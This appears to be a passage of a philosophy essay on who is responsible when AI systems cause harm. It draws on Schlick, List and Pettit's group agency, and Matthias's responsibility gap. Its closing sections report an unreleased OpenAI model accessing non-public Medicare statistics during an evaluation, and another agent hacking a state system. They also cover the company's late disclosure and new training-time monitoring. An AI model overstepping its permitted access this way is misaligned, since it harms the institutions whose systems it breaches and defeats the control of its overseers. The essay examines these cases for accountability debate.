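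Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that being responsible just means having motives that punishment or reward can usefully change. On that view, an AI model trained with rewards and penalties might already be responsible. Most philosophers find the view inadequate because we blame people for what they have already done. If only the effect on future behaviour mattered, it could sometimes be right to punish a person known to be innocent.

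Blaming an AI for a past act also requires deciding which thing counts as the AI that did it. If we blame the model's weights, every copy of the model is guilty of what one copy did, but if we blame a single run, it has usually ended before anyone notices the incident. Retraining the weights makes sense in either case because it will change what future copies do. That is a repair, and it would be a punishment only if the weights were the right thing to blame.

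### Committees and companies

Organisations are the best precedent for blaming something other than a human being. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. Their argument depends on the fact that a group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members.

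Suppose a committee of three at the clinic decides whether to let an AI agent read patients' files. The committee will approve the agent only if it is secure and would help patients.

| Member | Is it secure? | Would it help patients? | Should the clinic approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The three majority verdicts contradict each other. If the committee votes on the first two questions and accepts whatever follows, it will approve an agent that two of its three members would have rejected. If patients' files then leak, Ben and Cleo can say they opposed the agent, and Ana can say she had one vote in three. List and Pettit think the committee itself should then answer for the decision. Otherwise people could avoid blame by organising themselves so that no individual decides anything.

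The usual objection is that committees have no understanding or conscience of their own, so blaming one is at best an indirect way of blaming its members. List and Pettit can reply that the members supply the understanding and the procedure turns it into a decision, much as no single brain cell understands what the whole brain decides. They also don't think blaming the group excuses its members. Ana, Ben and Cleo may each deserve some blame for accepting such a procedure.

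List's later paper *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) tentatively extended the idea to machines that can make moral judgements and act on them. But an AI agent has no members and usually owns nothing, whereas every member of the committee can be ashamed of the leak, and a fine would leave the clinic with less money for things its staff care about. List partly allows for this difference by suggesting that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems work as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability to somebody else. Until a system plainly works as a moral agent, patients will have to rely on the liability arrangement for protection.

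### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there might be nobody to blame for harm done by a machine that learns while it works. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer can do this up to the point of sale, and the operator can do it afterwards by following the manual. But a learning machine changes its own behaviour, and eventually it does things that neither of them could have foreseen. The machine isn't a fit target for blame either. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

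The argument is serious because it uses the same conditions of control and knowledge that excuse Nadia when she mistypes a number. But it makes blame depend on too much foresight. The owner of an aggressive dog can't predict whom it will bite or when, but people still blame her for letting it off the lead near a playground, because she knew the kind of harm it might do and could have prevented it. A developer who gives an agent access to the internet without reliable limits on where it can go is in a similar position.

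Matthias could rightly reply that this works only for dangers that somebody knew about or should have known about, and that a learning machine may cause a new kind of harm. Such harms leave a gap in blame, though the gap probably shrinks each year, because after the first incident of any kind, nobody can say that the next was unforeseeable. A law could also make developers pay for all the damage their agents cause, which would compensate the victims without establishing that anyone had done wrong.

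### Who answered in Australia

The incident on the Australian government website is an example. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI said the model was searching for answers during an evaluation and did not reach any personal health records. The company learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address.

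A parliamentary committee held a hearing on AI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon began with an apology and said the breach "should not have happened", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also said the company now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorized internet use. Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the breach "utterly unacceptable", Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported.

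Much of what Kwon apologised for involved no responsibility gap, so blaming OpenAI for it requires no theory of machine agency. People at the company knew about the breach for weeks and wrote to a general inbox. They had control and knowledge, and Kwon admitted that waiting to learn more before telling anyone had been a mistake.

The breach itself is harder to judge. Kwon called it accidental, and cybersecurity experts described it as the first hack of its kind, so OpenAI might claim that nobody could have expected it in June. The dog owner's case suggests that this is a weak defence for a company that was testing a powerful agent with internet access, and it will be no defence for any later breach. KBC reported that when another OpenAI agent hacked a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing, the company told the state within 48 hours.

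Kwon gave no sign of having done anything wrong himself. He answered as an officer of a company, which is how List and Pettit would expect a group agent to answer, and nothing he said depended on whether the model could have known better. Answering questions does not mean accepting legal liability, however. Information Age reported that the Australian government was still considering whether the breach had broken the law. Laws against hacking often require that somebody intended the access or knew it was unauthorised. If nobody at OpenAI did, and the law does not recognise the AI agent as a person, a prosecutor may find that Matthias's responsibility gap remains in criminal law, even though the politicians could easily decide whom to question.
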